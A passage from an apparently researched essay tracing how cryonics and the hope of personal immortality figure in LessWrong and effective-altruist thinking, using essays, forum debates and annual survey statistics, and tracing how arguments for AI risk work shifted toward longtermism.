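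Next he compared a frozen person to a computer's hard drive. A computer will no longer start if someone overwrites its drive with zeroes, but he claimed that a specialist with the right microscope could still work out what had been there. To be sure of destroying the data, you would have to burn the drive. By the same reasoning, filling someone with cryoprotectant and cooling them slowly is not a reliable way to erase them. This argument relies on what cryonicists call the information-theoretic criterion of death, under which a person is dead only when no possible technology could recover the information that made them who they were.

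Yudkowsky then addressed personal identity. He suggested that readers who think survival requires the same atoms could imagine a future doctor putting the original atoms back in place. He considered this unnecessary, because modern physics gives particles no individual identities. He held that successful cryonics would preserve whatever a night's sleep preserves.

The rest of the essay is about morality. Yudkowsky thought that signing up showed that a person valued human life consistently and had at least a little hope for the future. He complained that the media had given the murder of 800,000 people in Rwanda a tiny fraction of the coverage they gave Michael Jackson's trial. He described cryonicists as people who had decided that nobody's death was acceptable, including their own. He wrote that he had met "one or two" selfish admirers of Ayn Rand among them, but that most wanted everyone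 to sign up.

Yudkowsky also told readers that they might be around to "reap what your era has sown", and so should take responsibility for the future. In 1995, More had said much the same about the environment, but Yudkowsky presented it as a duty as well as a matter of self-interest.

In 1998 More published a manifesto that rejected any obligation to sacrifice one's interests. Ten years later Yudkowsky reassured readers that wanting to live "isn't being selfish", because other people wanted them to live too. He evidently expected some of them to feel guilty about it. This embarrassment about self-interest came before effective altruists arrived in large numbers.

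Near the end of the essay, he wrote of living on: "My brother didn't. My grandparents won't." In January 2001 he had expected the singularity in 2008, but by the time he wrote the essay he no longer expected AI to arrive in time for his grandparents. He may also have given up hope of persuading them to sign up for cryonics.

### Hanson's hour and "Normal Cryonics"

Hanson had made his case with arithmetic on his web page. *Robin Hanson's Cryonics Hour*, a LessWrong post, describes his standing offer to reward anyone who had newly signed up for cryonics with an hour's discussion on any subject. Alcor's journal, Cryonics magazine, still featured him in 2017, with a profile and an interview. Some veterans resented the attention he and Yudkowsky received. One complained on LessWrong that newcomers acted as if they had invented the field's ideas, and said that he had coined "cryocrastinate" more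 than twenty years earlier.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Normal Cryonics* (January 2010), written after a gathering in Florida where young people who had signed up for cryonics could meet older ones. The organisers had paid for the young people's travel, which attracted more than the usual activists. By a show of hands, about a quarter worked in computing, another quarter in science and 15% in music or entertainment. He was astonished that 34% were women. Several couples had brought children, some of whom had had cryonics contracts since birth.

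Yudkowsky thought these people showed something of what life would be like if cryonics were routine. He described an office where everyone has a cryonics contract. An employee could save $300 a year by unticking a box, but colleagues would stare. He thought that few people would untick it, and that most people therefore refuse cryonics only because others do.

Yudkowsky's imagined office shows how strongly habit affects the choice to pay for cryonics, but not which habit is right. People would also keep paying for a useless treatment if the whole office had it. Yudkowsky still needs the argument that cryonics might work to show that paying for it is right.

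He then wrote that his little brother "isn't breathing and never will again", and that parents who can afford cryonics for their children but don't buy it are "lousy" parents. In 2008 he had pleaded with readers to save themselves. This time he accused parents of neglecting their children, a charge they could not answer by saying that they didn't mind dying themselves.

### What readers objected to

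Several readers of *You Only Live Twice* thought revival far less likely than supporters of cryonics did. One pointed out that a microscope may reveal traces of old data on a hard drive but not the order in which they were written, which weakened the comparison between hard drives and brains. Another asked whether memory might depend on activity that stops at death. In response, a third reader cited deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, an operation in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow. Patients survive it, so a person can persist through such an interruption. But as a critic replied, the operation lasts minutes and uses no antifreeze, so it can't show whether the brain's structure stays readable after decades of storage.

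*Optimism versus cryonics* (2010) turned the charge of wishful thinking back on critics of cryonics. Someone who hopes friendly AI will cure ageing during their lifetime needs fast technological progress, while a cryonicist can accept slow progress, or none for centuries, provided the preservation was good enough and the storage company lasts. This is a fair reply to people who count on living until the singularity, but it won't persuade someone who expects to die either way.

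Yudkowsky's $300 was the price for a young man. One healthy man of forty was quoted $1,900 a year for $200,000 of lifelong cover. Another commenter listed sixteen steps between becoming interested and posting the forms. Steve Harris, a physician and Alcor member since 1987, thought the "creep factor" was the greater obstacle. The novelist Frederik Pohl had always said that the chance wasn't worth the expense, but when a cryonics organisation offered to preserve him free of charge for the publicity, he declined and admitted that he found the idea too gruesome.

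One reader would refuse cryonics if there were even a small chance of waking up in a horrible world. A society that revives strangers is probably kinder than average, though it might have motives other than kindness. Others feared loneliness. Alicorn, a LessWrong writer, didn't want to wake up without her friends, and was looking for new ones who had already signed up.

**One life in an impartial sum.** A commenter on the 2008 essay granted that a future with present people still in it is better than one with the same number of replacements. But so many people have already died that one more survivor can add only a tiny part of the future's value. In the 2010 thread another reader wrote that living to see a transhuman age was "dwarfed by other considerations" for him. Yudkowsky's reply that other people want you to live doesn't answer this, since they would want the same for anyone the money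 might save. He was on firmer ground when he compared cryonics with cinema tickets and restaurant meals, which hardly anybody defends as the best use of money for the world. (Whether charities should pay for it is a separate dispute.)

Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, took the impartial side. He offered to be Alicorn's friend after revival if she would pay for his preservation, because his own budget was going to existential risk. She found this disturbing, and he may have been half joking. Still, he wanted to be preserved and put the work first when he couldn't pay for both, a choice few others in this history faced so directly.

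An intensive care nurse described a nightmare in which she had an aggressive cancer and wanted to refuse treatment, but felt pushed into it by rationalists who would think she didn't care about them. It was only a nightmare, but it suggests that by then some members felt pressured by the community's hostility to death.

### Three sign-ups at Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In June 2013 newspapers reported that he and two colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, had arranged to be frozen. Bostrom and Sandberg, a former Extropian, had chosen Alcor and would have only their heads preserved, while Armstrong had chosen the Cryonics Institute and would have his whole body preserved (Saul, 2013, *Academics at Oxford University pay to be cryogenically preserved*; UPI, 2013).

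These reports repeat one another, so they aren't independent evidence, and their prices are confused. Both mention the high cost of whole-body freezing, £130,000 or more than $200,000, although Armstrong had picked the cheaper provider. But the men's own words support the main facts. Armstrong wrote about his choice on LessWrong, and Sandberg later discussed his in Voxweb's *A remedy against dying*. Sandberg hoped for a slow, controlled death, to give him time to book a ticket to Arizona.

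The fullest account of Bostrom's reason for choosing to be frozen is in a Daily Mail article, copied to the Extropians' later mailing list in *Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong to be frozen after death* (Leitl, 2013). Bostrom observed that people in 1913 could not have foreseen today's world. He argued that the more uncertain the future is, the more sensible it is to "keep your options alive" by preserving the information in one's brain. This argument doesn't require revival to be likely. The writer Calum Chace reported that Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong put the chance of success at 15%.

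Sandberg thought waking up in a new world would be very exciting, and hoped to have his memories copied into a computer. Armstrong paid £25 a month and noted that a gym would cost more. He expected the world to be wonderful in 200 years, and wanted to sign up his unborn child "so she has the same chance". At £25 a month, forty years of premiums come to £12,000, or £80,000 per expected revival if the chance of success is 15%, excluding membership fees.

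Armstrong also admitted that he had come close to never signing up for cryonics. In *Cryocrastinating* (2013), he wrote that Hanson's offer of an hour's chat had "sealed the deal", because the interview was easier to focus on than "potentially saving the whole of my future". He invited other procrastinators to promise him money if they missed a deadline. His need for such a prompt suggests that fear of death was not his main motive.

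None of the three said he did his research because he wanted to live through the singularity, but Bostrom's longing for a very long life was no secret. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian 2015), Daniel Hill, a friend from graduate school, traced Bostrom's interest in science to his "understandable desire to live forever, basically". Khatchadourian found the same longing throughout Bostrom's articles, including a 2008 essay, written as a message from a future utopia, that urged readers to turn their "biggest gun" on ageing. Hill was describing Bostrom's interest in science in general, so his remark can't show why Bostrom took up AI risk in particular. Still, three leading researchers at the institute that did most to make the long-term future an academic subject had arranged to be cryonically preserved in the hope of seeing that future.

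### When superintelligence looks close

Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic about AI and wrote less about cryonics. In *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, Randall (2025) asked LessWrong readers why more of them hadn't changed their minds about cryonics. A cached thought is an opinion that someone keeps repeating without rechecking it. Randall reasoned that a cryonics contract is worth less if superintelligence is near and likely to be fatal, and he had expected some people to announce that they no longer wanted one.

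The replies pulled in both directions. One way to see why is to write the expected gain from a contract as

*d* × *g* × *r* × *L*

where *d* is the chance of dying before superintelligence arrives, *g* is the chance that it then turns out well, *r* is the chance that preservation has worked and somebody revives you, and *L* is the number of years you would gain.

A high risk of extinction lowers *g*, since an AI that kills everyone is unlikely to spare the people in storage. Short forecasts raise *r*, because the storage company has to survive for ten years instead of two hundred. Their effect on *d* depends on age. If superintelligence is ten years away, a healthy person in their early twenties, with a yearly risk of death of 0.07%, has a 0.7% chance of dying before it arrives. An 85-year-old with a yearly risk of 10% has a 65% chance. If superintelligence were two centuries away, both would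 almost certainly die first. A short forecast therefore makes cryonics nearly pointless for the young, who will probably live until AI either cures or kills them, but urgent for old or ill people, who may die shortly before a cure.

One commenter had written a script to calculate the costs and benefits of signing up for cryonics. When he assumed that by 2030 medicine would be extending life faster than people aged, signing up became a bad deal at every age. That is easy to believe for the young, but it shouldn't discourage the very old unless the script made other large deductions. He gave revival a 5% chance and assumed a lifespan of about 4,000 years afterwards. Someone of 85 has about a 41% chance of dying within five years, so on those figures signing up would add about 80 expected years.

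Saving for retirement makes less sense if the world will change completely within ten years, and one reader concluded that buying cryonics therefore meant giving up less. Another replied that the same forecast favours spending the money on a long holiday now. A pessimist could still reasonably buy a cryonics contract, since doom would also spoil most other long-term plans, and he would lose little by preparing for the case where he was wrong.

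Another reader valued cryonics as a symbol, reasoning that if people were more committed to life, fewer researchers might race to build something that could end it. Randall answered with two posts, from people Yudkowsky had been arguing with, which show that hatred of death can also make people want to race. One person wanted to live forever and thought AI offered a small chance, but a better one than anything else. The other accused anyone who needlessly delayed AI of having blood on their hands. By 2025, according to Randall, he was recommending cryonics as the better alternative to forcing the singularity, so that people who wanted to live would have a reason to wait. *Too soon*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety, describes being similarly torn after a mother's death between wanting AI to go faster and wanting it to go slower.

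Accounts differ on how many rationalists still care about immortality and cryonics. *Varieties of doom* describes LessWrong as driven by the "age-old quest to defeat death", while a commenter in Randall's thread doubted that cryonics had ever been a common or prominent topic there. The topic had not disappeared by March 2026, when the founder of Nectome, a brain preservation company, pitched its procedure to LessWrong readers in *Less Dead* (2026). One section is headed "I want you to live", the words that end Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Instead of the old appeal to small odds, *Less Dead* promises a "non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics", a procedure that preserves every synapse well enough, by the standards of current neuroscience, to keep long-term memories.

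That is the company's description of its own product. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at MIRI, flew to Oregon to question Nectome's team about it. In *Nectome* (2026), he judged the company's method probably much better than its competitors' but warned that the business might fail. He bought two preservations at an introductory price that started at $20,000.

Supporters now also argue that preservation could save the dying without a rush to superintelligence, because a preserved parent could wait until AI is safe. This only helps people who trust the procedure. A physician who shared the median estimate in McKenzie's survey, 25.5% under ideal conditions, would think there was about a 75% chance that the parent was already beyond recovery.

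## What surveys show about cryonics sign-ups and moral views

In 1996 Hanson proposed a survey of the Extropians' attitudes, and in 1999 den Otter suggested a poll on how many of them had signed up for cryonics. LessWrong's volunteers have done something close to both in most years since 2009, with an online survey of the site's readers that covers cryonics, life extension, politics and morality. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran it until 2014, and a member who writes as Screwtape has run it since 2022.

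If rationalists had come to care less about personal survival, the share with cryonics contracts should have fallen, and fewer of those without a contract should want one.

### Sign-ups since 2009

| Survey | Responses | Signed up, out of all respondents | Median estimate that cryonics works | Median estimate that someone now alive reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2014 (five surveys) | 5,590 | – | 10% | – |
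| 2016 | 2,565 | 47 (1.8%) | – | – |
| 2022 | 186 | 5 (2.7%) | 10% | 25% |
| 2023 | 558 | 24 (4.3%) | 10% | 20% |
| 2024 | 279 | 13 (4.7%) | 10% | 25% |

The 2016 figures come from *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, by the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research on preserving brains. The 2022 figures come from Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* (2023). LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such posts, includes the 2025 questionnaire but no results yet. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*, Screwtape planned to reuse most of the 2024 questions, so the series can probably continue.

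Five people are too few to support any claim about a trend. For 5 people in 186, the 95% interval (the range of true shares reasonably consistent with the sample) is about 1% to 6%. For 5 in the 172 who answered the cryonics question, it is about 1% to 7%. The 2016 share lies inside both ranges, so those two surveys do not show a fall or a rise.

The 2023 survey is large enough to say more. Its interval is roughly 3% to 6%, against 1.4% to 2.4% for 2016, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. But the two surveys reached different people. The organisers of the 2016 survey addressed the whole LessWrong "diaspora", including readers who had drifted away to other blogs, and such people were presumably less likely to have a contract. Many also skipped questions. Only 1,766 people answered another question about cryonics that year, and if equally few answered the one about signing up, the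 share was 2.7% and the gap shrinks a good deal. (Screwtape's later tally puts the 2016 total at 3,083, which would lower the share to 1.5%.)

The sign-up rate has not visibly fallen since 2016, and the apparent rise may come from a change in who responded. The rate could also hold steady without new sign-ups, because cryonics contracts last for decades and the surveys count old contracts the same as new ones. In 2016, 47 respondents already had a contract or were finishing the paperwork, and all 24 people who reported having one in 2023 could be among them.

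These rates are far higher than in the general population. Alcor had 1,062 members worldwide when Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, wrote *LessWrong and cryonics*. If 4% of American adults had signed up, there would be about ten million contracts.

Far more respondents say they want cryonics than have arranged it. In 2023, 24 had signed up, while 113 said they would like to but hadn't got around to it, and another 40 would have liked to but couldn't get it where they lived. The latter two groups together made up 27% of respondents, compared with 30% in 2022 and 24% in 2024, a decline small enough to be noise. The share who refused outright hardly changed, at 27% in 2022 and 2023 and 28% in 2024. Saying on a survey that you would like to sign up requires no commitment, and Armstrong's need for a deadline shows how long someone can want cryonics without signing up.

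In 2016, 252 of the 1,766 respondents mentioned above (14%) named cryonics as a major frustration with LessWrong, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation. That is more than five times the number who had signed up for it.

### More contracts, lower odds

For the estimates in the fourth column, respondents gave the probability that an average person frozen today will one day be restored to life, provided that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* quotes the question. In every period in the table, the median was 10% and the upper quartile was 30%, so a quarter of respondents put the chance at 30% or more.

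Alexander noticed an odd pattern in the 2012 answers, which recurred in 2013. Newcomers, whom he called "proto-rationalists", were more confident in cryonics than experienced members but less likely to have signed up. The newcomers gave cryonics an average chance of 21%, and none of them had signed up. The experienced members gave it 15%, and 13% of them had signed up. Nearly half of the newcomers (48%) rejected the idea of signing up altogether, compared with a quarter of the experienced members.

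His explanation was that experienced members were more willing to pay for an unlikely outcome if the benefit was large enough, and he thought that time spent on LessWrong might have taught them to. Anyone who thinks a contract is worth buying at a 15% chance must think it worth buying at 21%, so low odds cannot be what held the newcomers back, which partly supports his explanation. Hanson and Minsky had reasoned the same way in the 1990s.

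But the difference in odds was only marginally significant, and Alexander was comparing group averages. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong reader, suggested that the experienced group might contain both optimists who had signed up and a larger number of pessimists who hadn't. A quick look at the 2013 data supported this. Experienced members with contracts gave cryonics an average chance of 26%, and those without gave it 12%. The group's average was low because most of its members were sceptical and had no contract.

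Porter's figures resolve the paradox, but the odds people gave cryonics don't fully explain why one group signed up and the other didn't. The newcomers' estimates averaged 21%, so some of them must have put the odds at 26% or above, yet none had signed up.

Gwern tried to find out what, using individual answers from all the surveys between 2009 and 2014. He dropped people who said they had taken an earlier one, which left 3,920 responses, and 2,517 of these were complete enough to use. To measure experience he used karma, the points that LessWrong users get when others vote for what they write. He arranged the answers about signing up in order, from firm refusal to a signed contract, and calculated how closely each pair of measures moved together:

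- interest in signing up and estimated odds: 0.27
- interest in signing up and karma: 0.06
- estimated odds and karma: −0.04

The correlations fit Alexander's pattern, since people with more karma were slightly keener on cryonics and slightly more doubtful that it works. But they are tiny, and karma accounts for well under 1% of the variation in either of the other measures. The true effect of experience could be larger, because karma is an awkward measure of it. Most people had none and one had 15,000.

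Gwern also plotted the answers and saw a funnel shape, in which people with little karma gave widely varying estimates and those with a lot clustered around what he read as 12%. This counts against the suspicion that veterans sign up because they are overconfident, since some of them should then have given very high estimates. He then wrote code to compare two models, one in which experience affects sign-ups only through the estimated odds and another in which it also affects them directly. That comparison would have tested Alexander's explanation properly, but Gwern did not report which model fitted better.

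Even the strongest of the three correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation. A decade later the link was still weak. In *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics*, Andy McKenzie (2024) took the 2023 answers and found these median estimates:

| Attitude to cryonics, 2023 | Median estimate that it works |
|---|---|
| Signed up | 17.5% |
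| Would like to, but hasn't got around to it | 30% |
| Still considering it | 10% |
| Does not want to | 5% |

The procrastinators were more optimistic than the people who had signed up. McKenzie published the figures in response to the common remark that of course almost nobody wants cryonics, because almost nobody expects it to work. A 5% chance of a second life may be worth paying for, and in the late 1990s Hanson justified his own contract on his web page with odds not much higher.

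Age may explain more of this than character does. In the 2014 survey, people over 26 gave cryonics a median chance of 7%, below the most common answer overall, 10%. One reader of McKenzie's post pointed out that young people have less money and less reason to expect death soon, and may also assume that the methods will improve before they need them. Experienced members are probably older than newcomers. If so, a group that grew up and started earning would show Alexander's pattern of lower odds and more contracts, even if its members had learned nothing about betting on unlikely outcomes.

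The wording of the question also matters, because respondents must set aside the possibility of a catastrophe before revival. People who work on AI risk are the least likely to set that aside when deciding whether to pay for cryonics. In 2024 the median respondent saw a 30% chance of a catastrophe killing more than nine-tenths of humanity by 2100, which would lower a 10% chance of revival to roughly 7%. The question also leaves out whether people would want to be revived, though earlier arguments on LessWrong had often centered on the fear of waking up alone or in a horrible world.

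### Living to see the singularity

Most respondents think cryonics is less likely to succeed than other ways of living a very long time. They put the chance that somebody alive today will reach the age of 1,000 at 20% to 25%, about twice their estimate for reviving a frozen person. In 2024, a quarter of those who answered put the chance of somebody reaching 1,000 at 70% or higher.

Respondents also came to expect the singularity sooner. In 2016 the average respondent was 28, and the median forecast was later than 2060, when that respondent would be over 70. From 2022 to 2024 the median forecast was between 2040 and 2043. The median respondent in 2024 was 31 and would be about 47 in 2040.

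In 2016, a typical reader could expect to be old or dead when the singularity came, but by 2024 a typical reader could expect to be middle-aged. The surveys show no collapse in interest in cryonics among the young, although the reasoning about short forecasts that Randall's readers went through in 2025 implies there should have been one. This may be because people seldom cancel a cheap contract or rethink an old opinion.

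To work on AI risk for the sake of their own survival, people must expect to be alive at the singularity. More people expect this now than in 2016, but that isn't evidence that their own survival motivates them. Someone can expect to be alive at the singularity, dread it, and work on AI risk entirely for other people's sake.

### Moral views

About 60% of respondents in each of the last three surveys leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. This is limited evidence about their motives, because consequentialists disagree about whose good counts. For example, Yudkowsky's calculation about 60,000 lives was as consequentialist as any longtermist's.

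In 2023, Screwtape asked people how well various labels fitted them, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average for "longtermist" was 4.0, the midpoint. Of the 461 people who answered, 74 gave themselves a 6 or 7 and 93 a 1 or 2. "Effective altruist" also averaged 4.0, while "rationalist" averaged 5.4.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists in 2024 and found only lukewarm support for longtermism. This fits poorly with any simple account in which concern for the far future replaced the wish to live forever, since people who came to the field through effective altruism would then be expected to support longtermism strongly.

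One possible reason is that the case for AI risk work depends less on longtermism than it used to. Someone who expects superintelligence within fifteen years, and thinks it might kill everyone, can justify working on the risk for the sake of the eight billion people now alive, or their own children, without any view about the next million years. But a lukewarm answer fits other explanations equally well, including dislike of the word "longtermism". Moral views also don't establish motives, since people can believe that future generations matter enormously and still go to work because they like their colleagues.

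### Changed minds or changed membership

If the share of LessWrong readers with cryonics contracts had halved, the reason could be that half of those with contracts had cancelled, or that newcomers who had never signed up had doubled the site's readership.

Alexander's 2013 figures show how strong the second effect can be. If 13% of experienced members have contracts and no newcomers do, the sign-up rate is 4.3% when one reader in three is experienced. If newcomers join until only one in seven is experienced, the rate falls to 1.9%. These rates are almost the same as those in 2023 and 2016, respectively. The calculation leaves out everyone between the two groups, so it doesn't prove that the mix of readers caused the difference, but it shows that the rate could differ this much without anyone changing their mind.

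Readers' ages suggest that the membership turned over quickly in the early years. According to Screwtape, the average age was 27 in every survey from 2009 to 2014, and 28 in 2016. If the same people had stayed and nobody had joined, it would have risen by seven years. Older readers must have been leaving, or no longer filling in the survey, while younger ones arrived. The median estimate for cryonics nevertheless stayed at 10% afterwards. Either LessWrong attracts people who already hold that opinion, or new readers adopt it there.

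More recently, the respondents appear to be the same people growing older. Between 2022 and 2024, their average age rose from 30 to 32, and the share who said they had taken an earlier survey rose from 25% to 52%. If Alexander's pattern holds, more returning respondents should mean more cryonics contracts. The sign-up rate did rise, from 2.7% (5 contracts) to 4.7% (13 contracts), but with numbers this small the increase could easily be chance.

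Few of the newcomers came to LessWrong through effective altruism. In 2023, 149 survey respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel about a boy who wants to abolish death, and 21 through an effective altruism site. Even among those who had joined in the previous five years, only about 7% had come from an effective altruism site. Many readers still took up effective altruism: 27% counted themselves members of that community in 2023, and another 34% answered "sorta". Many people on LessWrong therefore belong to both waves, and the newcomers who came through the novel hardly represent a break with the old concerns.

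To avoid counting anyone twice, Gwern reasonably removed people who had answered an earlier survey. But they were the people whose opinions could have been compared over time to learn whether individuals changed their minds.

### Readers and the workforce

Most LessWrong readers do not work on AI risk. In the 2024 survey, 98 people had practical computing jobs such as programming, and 41 worked or studied in AI, which includes people who build it as well as people who worry about it. Only 27 worked for a nonprofit of any kind. When given a list of communities, 62 respondents said they belonged to the AI alignment community.

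Even those 62 are too few to show whether AI risk workers were more or less interested in cryonics than other readers. At the sign-up rate for the whole survey, about three of them would have cryonics contracts, and one more or one fewer would change their rate by a third.

The respondents aren't typical readers either. In 2024, 27% of those who answered had written a post that the moderators promoted to the front page, and Screwtape did not believe that was true of the site as a whole. Heavy users are the most likely to have signed up for cryonics, so the survey probably overstates how common contracts are among LessWrong's readers. It also misses anyone who works on AI risk in a government office or a company and never visits the site.

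Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, are a larger and looser group. About 5,500 of them answered his questions about identity in the 2025 survey. About 13% called themselves rationalists and 12% effective altruists, while far more chose "sorta" in both cases. Results from this readership are even weaker evidence about the few thousand people who work on AI risk professionally.

Screwtape asked about cryonics in each annual questionnaire from 2022 to 2024 but never asked why people work on AI risk. The closest questions were two in 2024, where respondents named the most important problem in their field and explained why they weren't working on it. Many named AI alignment, and around 45% of those who answered the second question said they were already working on the problem they had named. Screwtape did not ask whether they would continue if they knew they would die before it was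 solved.

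## How effective altruists argued for AI risk work

Effective altruists have explained at length why other people should work on AI risk. They were often asking for money or recruits, so their published appeals mainly show which reasons they expected readers to accept.

### A charity evaluator looks at the Singularity Institute

GiveWell recommends charities, mostly in global health, based on how much good they do per dollar. In a June post (GiveWell 2010), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that he thought some people around the Singularity Institute, including Vassar, considered all options and put doing good first, so their values "overlap strongly with ours". He believed that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think donating to the Institute was a good use of money.

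Two years later people were still asking GiveWell to evaluate the Institute, and Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute designed a superintelligence it believed to be Friendly and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He also thought the Institute had neglected a safer design, in which a superintelligence might recommend actions without carrying them out, just as Google Maps displays the best route and the driver decides whether to take it.

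Karnofsky then examined the Institute as he would any charity. It published little for the size of its staff, few eminent people endorsed its arguments, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 of its $541,080 budget to theft.

None of these objections concerned immortality. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on LessWrong, so he almost certainly knew that Yudkowsky hated death, but he did not suggest that the staff were trying to save themselves. He credited them with a "sincere wish" to help the world as much as they could. His testimony is useful because he was looking for faults, but he was judging the people he met around 2010 and could not know what had motivated Yudkowsky in 1996.

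Supporters of the Institute had often told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that it deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over your wallet. Karnofsky noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected the argument too. He still considered reducing extinction risk a promising cause, and advised donors who were set on it to put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared.

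### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

By 2016 Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell and now calls itself Coefficient Giving. He had decided to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), justified this with the three criteria by which Open Philanthropy chose its causes. A cause is important if solving the problem would do a lot of good, neglected if few others are working on it, and tractable if more work would make a difference. Effective altruists often write the test as a product:

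good done per extra dollar = (*good done* ÷ *share of the problem solved*) × (*share solved* ÷ *percentage rise in resources*) × (*percentage rise in resources* ÷ *extra dollars*)

The first factor measures importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. An extra million dollars increases funding by 10% in a field that spends $10 million a year, but by only 0.01% in one that spends $10 billion.

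Karnofsky's argument was mostly qualitative. On importance, he estimated at least a 10% chance that somebody would develop "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, within twenty years. He warned that authoritarians or terrorists might misuse it, or that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal. He thought a global catastrophe caused by a badly specified goal was unlikely overall, but bad enough to matter a great deal. On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working on these risks, most of them connected to effective altruism.

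His biggest reservation had been tractability, since transformative AI might be more than a century away and research done at the time might be irrelevant to the systems people eventually built. He changed his mind partly because he took more seriously the possibility that it would arrive within twenty years, and partly because he had learned of technical problems that researchers could already study, such as how to prevent a system trained with rewards from tampering with its reward signal.

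Between 2012 and 2016, Karnofsky revised his estimates of what might happen and what money could do about it. Neither text suggests that he had come to care about different people. In the body of the 2016 essay he does not count future generations, though permanent damage to the world would affect them. He expects AI to bring benefits such as better medical diagnosis, fewer road accidents and faster science, but he doesn't mention a cure for ageing.

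The test gives a donor's own survival almost no weight, since the donor is one person among billions. But it leaves open who else counts. Yudkowsky's 2002 calculation, which valued a 0.001-percentage-point rise in the chance of a good singularity at 60,000 lives, would fit into the first factor unchanged. Including future generations in the same formula would give a far larger figure.

### The trillions to come

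Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had worked on global poverty and founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge money to effective charities. His book *The Precipice* (2020) begins with the size of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves time for millions of generations to live and for people to end disease, poverty and injustice. If people reach other worlds, they may have trillions of years. Ord dedicates the book to the hundred billion people who came before us, the seven billion then alive and "the trillions to come". Even one trillion would be about 140 people for each person alive in 2020.

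Ord calls this stretch of time humanity's "lifespan". In 1992, More had wanted an unlimited lifespan for himself and his fellow Extropians.

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for a general audience. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours predicted that the book would make "a big splash". MacAskill supposes that humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, that the population stays at its present size, and that people live for about a century. On those assumptions, 80 trillion people would be still to come, or ten thousand for every person now alive.

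The argument from these numbers has three premises. Future people matter as much as present people, there may be enormously many of them, and some things we do now will affect whether they exist or how well they live. *The Case for Longtermism* concludes that the best actions available today are plausibly best because of their effects on the very distant future. It grants that effects become harder to predict the further off they are, but argues that the numbers may be large enough to make up for this. Extinction suits the argument particularly well because it is permanent, whereas a good law passed this year may be forgotten in 500 years.

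An action that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points saves, in expectation, 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive. Including MacAskill's 80 trillion future people adds another 800 million expected lives.

The second figure assumes that if humanity survives this danger, it will live out its million years. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries, long enough for some 40 billion people. That is five times the present population instead of ten thousand times. The enormous numbers depend on the danger being unusually high now and later falling to almost nothing, which is roughly what Ord means by a precipice.

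A reader with a person-affecting view will also reject the first premise, so the 80 trillion drop out and only the eight billion remain.

### What became of immortality

| Appeal | Who is to be saved | Benefits the author describes | The author's own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | The six billion people then alive | An end to 150,000 deaths a day | Discussed openly; he fears he may still be thinking selfishly |
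| Karnofsky, 2012 | Humanity, from extinction | None in particular | Not an argument |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Anyone a global catastrophe would harm | Better medicine, safer roads, faster science | Not an argument |
| Ord, 2020 | People now alive and trillions to come | An end to disease, poverty and injustice | Not an argument |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Future generations above all | A long and good future for humanity | Not an argument |

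Some of the old hope survives in Ord's book. An end to all disease would achieve much of what the Extropians wanted, especially for people who count ageing as a disease. Ord's future explorers of "billions of worlds" do what Yudkowsky dreamed of doing as a boy. But Ord doesn't suggest that his readers will be among them, and his opening case doesn't include uploading. MacAskill opens his book by asking readers to imagine an immensely long life in which they live through every human life in turn, so that they will care about the later lives as much as their own.

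Effective altruists who accepted that AI was dangerous still had to compare it with malaria, factory farming and pandemics before deciding where to give or work. Few Extropians had made this comparison. An Extropian who wanted to live for a thousand years would not have seriously considered funding malaria nets instead.

Most of the contrast between the table's first row and the others comes from a change of authors, so the table doesn't show that a group of people stopped wanting to live forever. Karnofsky came to AI from evaluating charities and Ord from work on global poverty, and neither had first argued for AI risk work as a way to save himself. Bostrom is the obvious exception. In 1998 he argued from his own wish to survive, and he later did much to make the far future a respectable subject.

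### Living people return to the argument

Just as longtermism was reaching a general audience, some effective altruists began to argue that AI risk work did not need it. In 2021 Carl Shulman, a research associate at Bostrom's institute, argued that governments should spend far more on preventing human extinction even if they cared only about their present citizens. 80,000 Hours called this the common-sense case.

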